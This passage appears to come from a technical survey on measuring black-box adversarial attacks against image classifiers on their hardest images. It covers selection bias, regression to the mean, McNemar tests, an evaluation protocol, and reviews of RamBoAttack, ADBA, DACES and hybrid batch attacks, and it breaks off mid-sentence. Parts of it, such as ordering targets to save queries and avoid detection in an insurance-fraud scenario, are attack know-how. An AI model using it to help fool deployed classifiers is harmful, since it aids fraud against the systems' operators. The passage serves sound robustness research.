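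The 5% cutoff is arbitrary. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, requires expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, which covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Krone's group used 5% for RIBA, Zheng's group called the top 30% hard, and Xu's group compared the hardest 20% and 10%. An experimenter who has the query count for every image can report several shares with almost no extra work, and should, because a result that holds at 5% but reverses at 4% or 10% is of little use.

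### Why the chosen images look easier next time

An image can get onto the list because it is hard to attack or because the attack was unlucky in that run. A random search that happens to try the wrong squares first may take 3,000 queries on an image that usually takes 800. The next run will probably take closer to 800.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains it for psychology experiments that single out the people with the lowest scores on one test and then look at their scores on another. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

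$$\text{expected second score}=r\times\text{first score},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Researchers often assume that random errors cancel out within the selected group, as they roughly do in the whole sample. Shanks shows with simulated data that they don't. The group with the lowest scores had mostly negative errors, because a negative error made selection more likely.

The same formula applies to query counts. Keep the standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 query cost, and assume that two runs of the same attack have a correlation of 0.6. The top 5% of a normal distribution starts 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the images in it average

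$$\frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05}=\frac{0.103}{0.05}\approx 2.06$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. In the second run, the same images average $0.6\times 2.06\approx 1.24$. The drop of 0.82 standard deviations is about 0.41 on the log10 scale, and $10^{0.41}\approx 2.6$. The attack therefore seems to have become 2.6 times cheaper on its hardest images, although nothing about it has changed. Only about three in ten of the images would be among the hardest 5% in both runs.

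(The factor of 2.6 applies to the geometric mean, which describes a typical image on the list. The ordinary tail mean falls by a factor of about 1.8, because a few images that are very expensive in the second run hold it up.)

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The factor would be 1.3 with a correlation of 0.9, and 5.3 with a correlation of 0.3. A fully deterministic attack has a correlation of 1 and shows no drop. If an attack used its whole query budget on an image and failed in the first run, it can't use more queries in the second, so any change makes the attack look more efficient.

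*Regression to the mean* (2005), a review in an epidemiology journal, reports that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group selected on its first measurement. Running a new attack only on the images on which an old attack failed is a follow-up of this kind.

### Luck and particular weaknesses

Besides bad luck, a weakness specific to A can make a rival look good on A's list. Shanks also considers a model in which each score combines a part common to both tests, a part specific to one test, and random error. For attacks, the common part is how hard the image is for both A and B. The specific part is a weakness of one attack, such as a misleading gradient that doesn't affect the other.

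Suppose that A and B are equally good, with a median of 200 queries each, and that common difficulty accounts for 40% of the variance in the log of the number of queries, each attack's particular weaknesses for 20%, and luck for the other 40%. The correlation is then 0.6 between two runs of A, as before, and 0.4 between a run of A and a run of B. The results on the 5% of images that took A the most queries in its first run are as follows.

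| Run | Standard deviations above the mean | Queries for a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| A, the run that chose the images | 2.06 | 2,150 |
| A, a new run | 1.24 | 830 |
| B | 0.83 | 520 |

Compared with A's original run, B appears about four times as efficient on hard images. A factor of 2.6 comes from luck and would disappear if A were run again. The remaining factor of 1.6 is a real difference on these images, but it arises because the list was chosen using A's results and so includes images that are particularly hard for A. If the list had been chosen using B's results, A would have appeared four times as efficient instead.

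The new run of A serves as a control group. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends measuring regression to the mean over a period without intervention, or in a control group from a research study. An experimenter can do this easily by rerunning A on its own hard images and using that result, rather than the original one, as the baseline for the new attack.

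### Fairer ways to choose the images

Choosing the images from one set of runs and comparing the attacks on another, with new random choices, keeps luck in the first set from biasing the comparison. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) similarly recommends taking two baseline measurements, using one to select people and the other in the analysis. Separate runs don't help with a deterministic attack, because its second run is identical, and they don't make the list of images hardest for A fair to A.

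Using more runs to select the images makes the list less fair in one respect. In the example, choosing the images by A's average over five runs instead of one finds images that are harder for A, which typically needs about 1,130 queries in a new run rather than 830. But B's advantage over that new run grows from 1.6 times to 1.8 times, because the list reflects A's particular weaknesses more accurately.

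A third attack, C, can choose the images instead, so that luck in A's and B's own runs doesn't affect the choice. But C may resemble one of them. If C's query counts have a correlation of 0.5 with A's and 0.3 with B's, A will appear to need 1.6 times as many queries as B on C's hard images, even if A and B are equally good. Using Square Attack to choose the images for a test between another random search and an attack that estimates gradients would probably put the other random search at a disadvantage. C also has to be strong enough, since a weak attack fails on far more than 5% of the images.

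Pooling several attacks makes the list depend less on any one of them. Xu and colleagues define an image's difficulty this way, as the expected effort over a family of attacks. The result still depends on which attacks are in the family. For example, an average over the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack would count gradient problems twice, because two of the three are versions of sPGD.

The selection also depends on how the attacks' query counts are combined. If two attacks take 50 and 80 queries on an image and a third fails, which is recorded as 10,000 queries, the average is 3,377. That single failure could put the image on the hard list. The minimum is 50, which makes the image easy, and it is the right measure for an attacker who can pick the best attack for each image. Averaging the image's ranks across attacks is usually a safer way to represent the whole pool, because a failure then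 counts as last place in one ranking rather than as an arbitrary 10,000 queries. A and B can both be in the pool, but the runs that choose the images should again be separate from the runs that compare the attacks.

Another solution is to list the hardest images for each attack and test both attacks on both lists. If each attack wins on the other's list, the result is what two equal attacks would produce. If B wins on both lists, the case for B is strong. But this test can miss real differences. In the example, if the run that chose B's list also counted as B's result, B would have to be more than four times as efficient as A overall to win on that list. With a new run of B, 1.6 times would be enough.

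Another option is to compare each attack's tail mean over its own hardest images instead of a shared list. The choice of images then favours neither attack, and luck needn't be removed, because an attacker who makes one attempt per image is affected by bad luck too. A tail mean of 6,000 against 10,000 is useful to someone budgeting for the worst 5% of attempts. But it doesn't show which attack would do better on a given hard image, because the two attacks' lists may have few images in common.

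Quad-CLEVER, the distance estimate from Xu's group, ranks images before any attack has run, so luck in an attack can't affect the ranking. However, it needs access to the model's weights and may misrank images where the gradient is misleading. Its rankings also agreed better with PGD than with TOG, so even a list made without an attack can favour some attacks over others.

### How many images this takes

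For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a list of $n$ images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}.$$

A test set of 1,000 images has 50 in its hardest 5%. If an attack breaks half of them, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, so its true success rate on such images could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 hard images, and therefore a test set of about 7,700.

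By this standard, many test sets are too small. The hardest 5% of the 200 images in the DPAttack comparison is ten images, which gives a margin of error of about 31 points. The 2,000 images used to test GFCS give 100 hard images and a margin of 10 points. Krone's 9,498 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images would give 474, enough for a margin of 4.5 points.

Running each attack ten times on the same 50 images gives a much better estimate of how it does on those images, but another 50 hard images could still give a different result.

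### Comparing attacks image by image

If both attacks try the same images, comparing them image by image is more informative than comparing two success rates with wide margins of error. Suppose the list has 50 images. Attacks A and B both break 16 of them and both fail on another 16. Of the other 18, A alone breaks 4 and B alone breaks 14. The success rates are 40% for A and 60% for B. A test that treats these as results from two unrelated groups of 50 images gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

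The exact McNemar test looks only at the 18 images on which the attacks disagree. If neither attack had an advantage, each of those images would be equally likely to go to A or B, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 14, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{18}{j}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{18}=2\times\frac{4{,}048}{262{,}144}\approx 0.03.$$

The test provides stronger evidence from the same results because it excludes the variation between images that are easy or hard for both attacks.

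*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses this test throughout. In one comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, sparse-AutoAttack broke six images that GRS missed, and GRS broke none that sparse-AutoAttack missed. That gives $p=2\times(1/2)^6\approx 0.03$, so a difference of six images in 1,000 can be statistically significant. If sparse-AutoAttack had broken only five such images, $p$ would have been 0.06. On a hard list of ten images, the attacks would therefore need to disagree on at least six, all in favour of the same attack, for $p$ to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

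The McNemar test uses only success and failure. If both attacks break nearly every image on the list, the experimenter can instead use a sign test, which counts the images on which each attack used fewer queries, leaves out ties, and applies the same coin-toss calculation.

Neither test removes selection bias. Suppose A and B each fail on 50 of 1,000 images, and 25 of these failures are shared. On the full set, A breaks 25 images that B doesn't, and B breaks 25 that A doesn't, so the test shows no difference. On A's 50 failures, B alone breaks 25 images and A alone breaks none, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000006 in favour of B. On B's 50 failures, the p-value is the same but favours A. The calculation is correct each time, but the test assumes that either attack could break an image the other didn't, and among A's failures only B could.

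Tuning can introduce a similar bias. If B's inventors adjust its settings until it does well on a particular hard list, its result on that list will be too good. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* avoids this by choosing all of GRS's settings on images that don't appear in the final evaluation.

### A short protocol

The following procedure compares attacks A and B on the hardest 5% of images for one classifier.

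1. Before running anything, write down the classifier, the norm and distortion limit, the query budget, the share, the reference attacks, and the rule for ties. Tune A and B on images that will not be in the test.
2. Collect the test images and remove those that the classifier already gets wrong. About 7,700 must remain for a margin of 5 points on the hard subset. With 1,000, expect a margin of 14 points.
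3. Choose at least two reference attacks that work in different ways, such as a random search and an attack that estimates gradients. Don't use A or B. Run each reference attack three or more times on every image, and record the query on which it first succeeds.
4. For each reference attack, take the median query cost of each image over the runs, counting a failure as higher than any success. Rank the images, average the ranks across the attacks, and keep the top 5%. If ties cross the cut-off, include all of the tied images and report the larger share.
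5. Run A and B on all the images, with the same budget. Don't stop at the hard subset, because the full results are needed in the next two steps.
6. On the hard subset, report each attack's success rate and capped mean, the number of images that only A or only B broke, and the exact McNemar p-value. Give the same figures for the full set, along with each attack's tail mean over its own hardest images.
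7. Repeat the comparison for the hardest 1%, 10% and 20%. Then make one hard list from A's results and one from B's, and compare the attacks on both lists using new runs. If the winner changes, say so next to the main result.
8. Publish the query count for every image, attack and run, so that other people can choose the hard images by a different rule.

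## How attack comparisons change on hard images

In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) made one of the most thorough comparisons of attacks on hard cases. They ran several decision-based attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, studied the cases in which the attacks failed, and designed a new attack for those cases. They presented the results in 2022 at NDSS, a computer-security conference.

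The older attacks in the comparison were Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image, and uses the labels of nearby images to estimate how to adjust that direction.

### Hard pairs of images

The main tests were targeted, so each attack needed two images. The source image is the one the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel, and the starting image is an ordinary picture from the target class, such as "dog". The attack gradually changes the starting image to look like the source image while the classifier still labels it "dog". The distortion is the remaining difference between the changed image and the source image.

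Vo and colleagues define a hard case as a pair of source and starting images for which an attack can't get the distortion below a chosen threshold within a set query budget. The same source image can belong to an easy pair and a hard one. For example, a white stork was easy to get misclassified as a digital watch but hard to get misclassified as a goldfish. When HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT were used to get a car misclassified as a dog, the distortion stopped falling, even with 100,000 queries.

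CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, each with nine possible wrong labels, which makes 90,000 pairs. With a budget of 50,000 queries per pair, a single attack could use up to 4.5 billion queries. All the experiments in the paper took about 1,800 hours on two GPUs, which may help explain why such comparisons are rare.

Researchers had noticed much earlier that some pairs of classes are harder to attack than others. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports the success rate for each pair of original and target digits, based on 90,000 attempts to turn MNIST test digits into each of the other nine digits. Attempts failed more often for pairs that needed more distortion on average, because more of those attempts reached the distortion limit.

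### How a search gets stuck

Vo and colleagues attribute hard cases to two of the causes described earlier, trapped searches and misleading gradients, which they think occur together. Where the boundary is nearly flat or the attack is close to a local minimum, the true gradient is small, so the attack's estimate of it is mostly random error. The attack then uses its queries on steps that make no progress.

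They demonstrated this with a toy classifier that has only two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Its decision boundary is the curve

$$z_2=(z_1-2)(z_1-1)^2(z_1+1)^3.$$

Points above the curve belong to the target class and points below it to the source class. An attack starts above the curve and looks for the point in the target class closest to a given source point.

The curve has two dips, one down to $-2.05$ at $z_1\approx 0.10$ and the other to $-2.93$ at $z_1\approx 1.74$. A ridge between them rises to zero at $z_1=1$. Suppose the source point is at $(1,-4)$, a position invented for this example. The bottom of the left dip is then 2.15 from the source point, and the bottom of the right dip is 1.30 from it. To get from the left dip to the right one in small steps, an attack must pass over the ridge, where every point in the target class is at least 4 from the source point. An attack that only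 tries to reduce the distance will stay in the left dip.

Vo and colleagues ran each attack 100,000 times on their toy classifier, with the same starting point but different random choices. HopSkipJump found the best point in 2.5% of its runs, while Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found it. With a different starting point, all three could find it.

### How RamBoAttack escapes

RamBoAttack combines an existing attack with a new search method called BlockDescent. It works in three stages.

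1. Run HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until the distortion almost stops falling. On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack checks this every 400 or 500 queries.
2. Switch to BlockDescent, which picks a small square in one colour channel at random and moves its values towards the source image. If the whole picture is now closer to the source image, query it, and keep the change if the target label survives. After trying every position, reduce the step size and start again.
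3. When BlockDescent also stops making progress, use Sign-OPT to refine the result.

BlockDescent never accepts an image further from the source image, so it can't climb over the ridge in the toy example, but it can jump across. At the bottom of the left dip, the larger of the two coordinate differences from the source point is 1.95. With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, BlockDescent would first try steps of that size, which fail, and then divide the step size by 1.2 to get 1.63. A sideways step of this size lands above the right dip, still in the target class and slightly closer to the source point, at a distance of 2.08 instead of 2.15. From there, the attack can move down to a distance of about 1.30.

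On the toy classifier, RamBoAttack found the best point or one close to it in all 100,000 runs. HopSkipJump's 2.5% includes only runs that found the best point, which seems to be a slightly stricter standard, but the difference is unlikely to matter much.

Changing small squares may also help because only part of a picture determines its label. In the hard cases that Vo's group examined, RamBoAttack concentrated its changes in the areas that Grad-CAM, a tool for visualizing what a network relies on, marked as important for the target label, while the other attacks spread their changes over the whole picture. These examples were selected, so they suggest an explanation but don't test it.

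### Ten times fewer hard cases, or two

In the test on all 90,000 CIFAR-10 pairs, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as either HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT at distortion thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1. This ratio depends heavily on the threshold.

| Distortion threshold | Older attacks' failures per RamBoAttack failure |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | about 2 |
| 0.8 | about 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | about 10 |

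(The figure for 0.3 compares HopSkipJump with the version of RamBoAttack that begins with it, on a smaller sample of 900 pairs.)

A distortion of 0.9 is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. According to Vo and colleagues, the papers that introduced HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT reported distortions below 0.3 after 10,000 queries. An attack that is still at 0.9 after 50,000 queries has therefore done far worse than usual. RamBoAttack rarely does this badly, but at stricter thresholds it fails almost as often as the other attacks.

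The 900 pairs come from what Vo's group call a balanced set, with ten images from each CIFAR-10 class and all nine wrong labels for each image. Many earlier papers picked a target class at random or always used the next class in the list, which could miss combinations where hard cases are common. The results on the balanced set after 50,000 queries are as follows.

| Attack | Median distortion | Mean distortion | Standard deviation |
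|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.319 | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.273 | 0.460 | 0.683 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.267 | 0.420 | 0.562 |
| RamBoAttack, starting with HopSkipJump | 0.260 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| RamBoAttack, starting with Sign-OPT | 0.261 | 0.306 | 0.193 |

HopSkipJump's median is only 5% higher than that of the RamBoAttack version that starts with HopSkipJump, but its mean is 53% higher. The median had been the usual measure for decision-based attacks, but a few very bad pairs barely affect it, so Vo and colleagues report the mean as well.

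Boundary Attack has the worst median in the table, but its mean is better than those of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. After 25,000 queries, it was the worst on both measures. Over the next 25,000, its mean fell from 0.674 to 0.399, while HopSkipJump's fell only from 0.507 to 0.460. Results on the toy classifier would not predict this, because Boundary Attack never found the best point there and HopSkipJump sometimes did.

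The standard deviations make it possible to estimate roughly how many pairs are responsible for HopSkipJump's higher mean. Suppose that HopSkipJump does as well as RamBoAttack on most pairs but ends with an extra distortion of $e$ on a share $p$ of them. If those pairs are otherwise typical, the differences in mean and variance are

$$pe=0.460-0.300=0.160,\qquad p(1-p)e^2=0.683^2-0.178^2\approx 0.435.$$

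Solving these equations gives $p\approx 5.6\%$ and $e\approx 2.9$. The same calculation for Sign-OPT, using the version of RamBoAttack that begins with it, gives 4.5% and 2.6. Real results won't divide neatly into two groups, but the estimate suggests that nearly all of RamBoAttack's advantage in mean distortion could come from about one pair in twenty.

On ImageNet, RamBoAttack also has an advantage on typical pairs. The balanced set pairs one image from each of 200 classes with five target classes, for a total of 1,000 pairs. After 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump had a median distortion of 4.87 and a mean of 7.09. The version of RamBoAttack that begins with HopSkipJump had a median of 3.92 and a mean of 4.80, which are 20% and 32% lower.

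### Results on the hard sets

Vo and colleagues also compared the attacks on separate sets of hard and easy pairs.

| Set | Pairs | Selection rule, after 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| A, hard | 400 from CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack's distortion was at least 0.9 |
| B, hard | 400 from CIFAR-10 | At least 0.9 for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT |
| C, easy | 400 from CIFAR-10 | At most 0.6 for all three older attacks |
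| D, hard | 115 from CIFAR-10 | At least 0.9 for RamBoAttack |
| ImageNet, hard | 120 | At least 15 for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT |
| ImageNet, easy | 120 | At most 7 |

RamBoAttack did much better than Boundary Attack on set A and much better than HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT on set B. On the easy CIFAR-10 pairs in set C, it did about as well as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. On ImageNet, it did better on both sets.

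On set B, RamBoAttack's success rate is close to those of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT at small query budgets, because it is still running one of those attacks. It pulls ahead at around 10,000 queries, roughly when it switches to BlockDescent, which is good evidence that the switch causes the improvement.

The size of the gap on sets A and B is less reliable because both sets consist of pairs on which the older attacks failed. This selection effect, described earlier, favours RamBoAttack.

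Set D, which contains only pairs on which RamBoAttack failed, addresses part of this problem. Even on this set, RamBoAttack had lower mean and median distortions and higher success rates than all the older attacks. Its lead was especially large with 25,000 queries and distortion limits above 1.0. If RamBoAttack had solved one group of hard pairs but failed on another that the older attacks could handle, the older attacks should have done better on set D.

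This is strong evidence that RamBoAttack is better on hard CIFAR-10 pairs, because the selection of set D worked against it. But set D has only 115 pairs, and it doesn't show how much of the gap on sets A and B comes from selection. The count over all 90,000 pairs and the results on the balanced sets are better guides to the size of the advantage, because no attack's results were used to choose those pairs.

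### A hard pair may not be a hard image

To test how much the starting image matters, Vo's group took 100 hard pairs from set A and 100 from set B and tried ten other starting images for each. They gave the attacks 50,000 queries for each new pair. The older attacks' distortions varied widely from one starting image to another, while RamBoAttack's varied much less.

A good starting image for one attack can be a bad one for another. When the goal was to get an image of a car classified as a dog, Boundary Attack did better starting from one picture of a dog, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT did better starting from a different one.

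An attacker may therefore have a simpler way to escape a trap, which is to restart from another picture when HopSkipJump stops making progress. A budget of 50,000 queries allows five attempts of 10,000 each. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of avoiding the trap, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. The real chance of avoiding it could be much lower for hard source images. The paper's experiments don't include a version of HopSkipJump that restarts within the same budget.

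Vo and colleagues discuss trying several starting images. They object that nobody knows how to recognise a good one in advance, that trial and error uses more queries and may alert the operator, and that the attacker may have few images to choose from. Having few images is a real limitation, but the extra queries matter less when RamBoAttack is also allowed 50,000.

The choice of target label also affects difficulty. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tests BASES, an attack that relies on surrogate models, on 100 images and a DenseNet-121 classifier. When the target was the classifier's second most likely label, BASES succeeded on every image, in an average of 1.02 queries. When the target was the least likely label, it succeeded on 97% of the images and needed an average of 2.20 queries. The images and classifier were the same in both cases, although both targets were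 easy by the standards of most query attacks.

In untargeted attacks, most of RamBoAttack's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears. On the balanced set, it did about as well as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, with a success rate of roughly 97% at a distortion limit of 0.5 and a budget of 25,000 queries. An untargeted attack can succeed by reaching any wrong class, so getting stuck on the way to one of them may not matter. On ImageNet, RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and better than HopSkipJump.

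The hard pairs in *RamBoAttack* differ from the images that Zheng and colleagues found difficult for every method. They attribute that difficulty partly to distance from the decision boundary. If an image is far from every boundary, changing the starting picture won't make it easy to attack.

Defences can also change the comparison. Vo's group tested a region-based classifier, which labels many random points around an image and returns the most common label, making the boundary look noisy to an attacker. RamBoAttack did better than the older attacks against this defence, probably because BlockDescent doesn't need to locate the boundary precisely or estimate a gradient. On an adversarially trained network, RamBoAttack only matched HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Its success rate at a distortion limit of 1.0 and a budget of 25,000 queries was about 43%, compared with about 99% on the undefended network.

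### ADBA's smaller advantage on harder images

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports both medians and means for an untargeted decision-based attack, which gives some idea of how the attack does on harder images. The attack raises or lowers each pixel value by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of increases and decreases.

RayS, the older attack that ADBA builds on, uses a binary search to measure how strong each pattern must be to flip the label. This takes about ten queries per pattern for a precision of 0.001. ADBA skips this measurement and tries two patterns at the same strength. If only one flips the label, that pattern is better. If both do or neither does, ADBA changes the strength and tries again.

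An improved version, ADBA-md, picks a strength at which each pattern has an estimated 50% chance of flipping the label. If the chance is $a$ and the two patterns are independent, exactly one succeeds with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is highest at $a=0.5$. Half of the comparisons then give a winner, so ADBA-md needs an average of two comparisons, or four queries. In the experiments, it used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round.

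The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images per network, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. In each cell below, the first number is for RayS and the second for ADBA-md.

| Network | Median queries | Mean queries | Failures per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 295 / 115 | 470 / 198 | 0 / 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 721 / 273 | 1,244 / 686 | 12 / 5 |
| Inception-v3 | 339 / 148 | 672 / 377 | 12 / 2 |
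| ViT-B32 | 414 / 188 | 1,005 / 629 | 12 / 3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 321 / 132 | 670 / 311 | 2 / 2 |

(The table leaves out DenseNet-161. The paper's mean and median for RayS on that network are identical to those for HopSkipJump on Inception-v3, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying error.)

Across five networks, ADBA-md's median query count is 55% to 62% lower than RayS's, while its mean is 37% to 58% lower. The reduction in the mean is smaller on every network, which suggests that ADBA-md saves proportionally fewer queries on harder images.

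For ResNet-50, the reported means and medians are enough to bound how many queries each attack needed on the harder half of its images. An attack's overall mean is the average of its means for the easier and harder halves, and its mean for the easier half must lie between zero and the median. RayS must therefore have averaged between 1,766 and 2,487 queries on its harder half, and ADBA-md between 1,098 and 1,371 on its own. This means ADBA-md used between 22% and 56% fewer queries than RayS on the harder half, compared with 62% fewer at the median.

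ADBA-md stays ahead of RayS on harder images, but its relative lead narrows. With 1,000 queries, ADBA-md and plain ADBA had success rates of about 90%, compared with about 80% for RayS, and ADBA-md never failed more often than RayS in the full test. The paper doesn't give separate results for the hardest 5% of images, so the saving in queries there could be smaller still, or larger. ADBA makes no random choices, so luck wouldn't affect its place in such a comparison.

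Designers of newer attacks are still concerned with starting images and with local optima, the traps that RamBoAttack was meant to escape. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, propose a new way to choose search directions and also consider local optima. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) introduces a targeted attack that makes more use of the starting image by preserving the edges of its objects and changing the areas between them.

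### Consistency across networks

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) claims that its untargeted attack, DACES, has a 100% success rate and performs consistently across networks. Neither claim shows how well DACES does on hard images.

DACES creates a group of randomly changed copies of the original image, usually 23, and favours those with small changes that produce a wrong label. It uses the best copies to decide where to search next. If no copy in the first group produces a wrong label, it tries larger and larger changes until one does. A 100% success rate here means that DACES always found an adversarial example, however distorted. HopSkipJump normally has one from the start.

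The consistency claim is about average results on different networks. Duwe and colleagues used 200 images per network and measured the area under the curve of distortion against queries, where smaller is better. Across seven ImageNet networks, the area ranged from about 90,000 to 214,000 for DACES and from about 79,000 to 715,000 for CGBA, an older attack that adapts its path to the shape of the boundary. CGBA was the best attack on three networks, and DACES was the best on the other four, all ResNets.

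On CIFAR-100, DACES came third of five attacks by average area, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump. It still has the best average performance across both datasets, as the paper claims, if all eleven networks count equally, because the much larger ImageNet areas dominate that average. Even an attack that does equally well on every network could perform badly on each network's hardest 5% of images.

In another, more relevant test, Duwe's group calculated the distortion of a "virtual best attack", which uses whichever of the five attacks gives the lowest distortion on each image. On ImageNet, the average was 1.44 with all five attacks and 2.26 without DACES. DACES must therefore give much lower distortion than the other four attacks on at least some images.

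DACES's average gain could come from the images on which every other attack does badly, but it may also come largely from particular networks. On an adversarially trained ResNet-101, even the best competing attack's area was 58% larger than DACES's. The average doesn't show whether DACES changes the ranking or widens the gap on hard images within a network.

### A reversal on the hardest 5%

In their test of RIBA against Inception-v3, the example at the start, Krone and colleagues explicitly report results for the hardest 5% of images. Square Attack needs slightly fewer queries overall, but RIBA needs fewer on the hardest 5%.

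If the overall averages and those for the hardest 5% cover the same set of attacked images, the averages for the other 95% are, for Square Attack and RIBA in turn,

$$\frac{221-0.05\times 2{,}779}{0.95}\approx 86,\qquad \frac{239-0.05\times 2{,}069}{0.95}\approx 143.$$

RIBA then needs about 65% more queries than Square Attack on the easier images and 26% fewer on the hardest 5%. These differences almost cancel out in the overall averages because the hardest 5% account for about 63% of Square Attack's queries and 43% of RIBA's.

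The result comes from RIBA's inventors, and the overall averages leave out failed attacks. If the hardest 5% of images differ between the attacks, RIBA might not outperform Square Attack on the images that take Square Attack the most queries.

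## When the hard images matter, and to whom

Square Attack needs fewer queries than RIBA on easy images, and RIBA needs fewer on hard ones. Which attack is better depends on what it is used for. There are four common uses, and each calls for a different summary of the results.

| Aim | Freedom to skip hard images | Most useful summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier on one given image | None | Success rate at the attacker's own query budget, and the tail mean |
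| Collect as many adversarial examples as possible for a total number of queries | Complete | Queries per adversarial example |
| Estimate how many images a model withstands | Only to save effort, because skipped images still count | Share of images that no attack broke |
| Rank attacks as search methods | None | Success curves, and an image-by-image comparison on a shared hard subset |

### An attacker who can choose the images

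An attacker who only wants many adversarial examples can ignore the hardest 5% of images. In their 2018 poster, Suya and colleagues give the example of insurance fraud with medical images, where every adversarial example benefits the attacker and every query risks detection.

Suppose the attacker moves on to a new image after $q$ queries without success. If $C(q)$ is the capped mean at that limit and $S(q)$ the success rate, each adversarial example costs an average of

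$$\frac{C(q)}{S(q)}$$

queries. In the invented example, Attack A costs $100/0.95\approx 105$ queries per adversarial example with a limit of 100 queries. Attack B does best with a limit of 200, which gives $200/0.95\approx 211$. A is therefore twice as good for this attacker, although B is the only one that can break the hard images. DPAttack's results on ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 show how much an early exit can save. Giving up after 100 queries costs about 630 queries per adversarial example, compared with 3,500 for an attacker who continues to 5,000.

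An attacker can save even more queries by predicting which images are easy to attack. The poster tested a simple way to do this when the goal was to make a classifier label cats as ships. The attacker started with the cats to which the classifier already gave the highest probability of being a ship. With AutoZOOM, collecting 50 adversarial examples from 500 images in this order took 3.7% of the queries that random order needed. That was about 1.5 times as many as the best possible order, which an attacker could know only afterwards. Looking up the probabilities takes one query per image, which adds at most ten queries for each of the 50 examples.

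Random order is a weak baseline here, though, because AutoZOOM used most of its queries on images it failed to break. A limit below 10,000 queries per image would have avoided much of that waste without any ranking.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea into a two-phase attack. The attacker also has a few local models that do the same task as the target. In the first phase, the attacker uses PGD on the local models to make a candidate adversarial example from each image, and tries each candidate on the target with a single query. The attacker starts with the candidates that fool the most local models, and breaks ties by choosing those that took fewer PGD steps.

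If a candidate fails, the target's scores still show how close it came. For an untargeted attack, the measure is

$$\ell=\max\Bigl(0,\;\log f_y-\max_{i\neq y}\log f_i\Bigr),$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $f_i$ that of label $i$. In the second phase, a query attack such as AutoZOOM starts from the failed candidates, beginning with the lowest $\ell$.

The group tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained to resist attacks, and on 100 ImageNet images with an undefended DenseNet. The CIFAR-10 attack was untargeted, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, and the ImageNet attack had to produce the least likely label. The table gives the total number of queries, averaged over five AutoZOOM runs.

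| Test | Adversarial examples wanted | Best possible order | Two-phase attack | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust network | 10 | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
| CIFAR-10, robust network | 100 | 108 | 826 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 28 | 15,046 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

With ranking, the attacker finds ten adversarial examples in only 20 queries, compared with 24,054 in the random-order attack, but most of that reduction comes from trying every candidate once before starting a long search on any image. In the random-order attack, AutoZOOM works on each image until it succeeds or runs out of queries, and only then does the attacker try the next one. Trying every candidate once, still in random order, would produce ten successes in about 101 queries, because roughly one candidate in ten works immediately. Ranking the candidates reduces those 101 queries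 to 20.

Ranking can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Without local models, the attacker can rank the original images only by the target's own scores. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the queries needed to find ten adversarial examples from 25,005 to 1,070, of which about 1,000 were probably spent scoring each image once. On ImageNet, however, the first adversarial example took 32,490 queries with ranking and 22,178 in random order. By the tenth, ranking had used fewer queries, 257,594 against 421,365. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet networks overfit to natural images, which would make their scores on unchanged images a poor predictor of how many queries an attack needs.

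There is therefore a strong case against tail evaluation for this kind of attacker, and a defender worried about one should look at the easiest images. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, the hybrid attack with AutoZOOM failed on about a third of the images, but those failures gave no protection against an attacker who wanted any ten images.

### An attacker with one image

Someone who wants a face-recognition system to accept one particular photograph can't swap it for an easier one. Before the attack starts, the chance of success is the attack's success rate at whatever number of queries the attacker can afford, assuming that the photograph resembles the test images. Each failed query makes it more likely that the image is a hard one. After $q$ queries without success, the chance that another $n$ will be enough is

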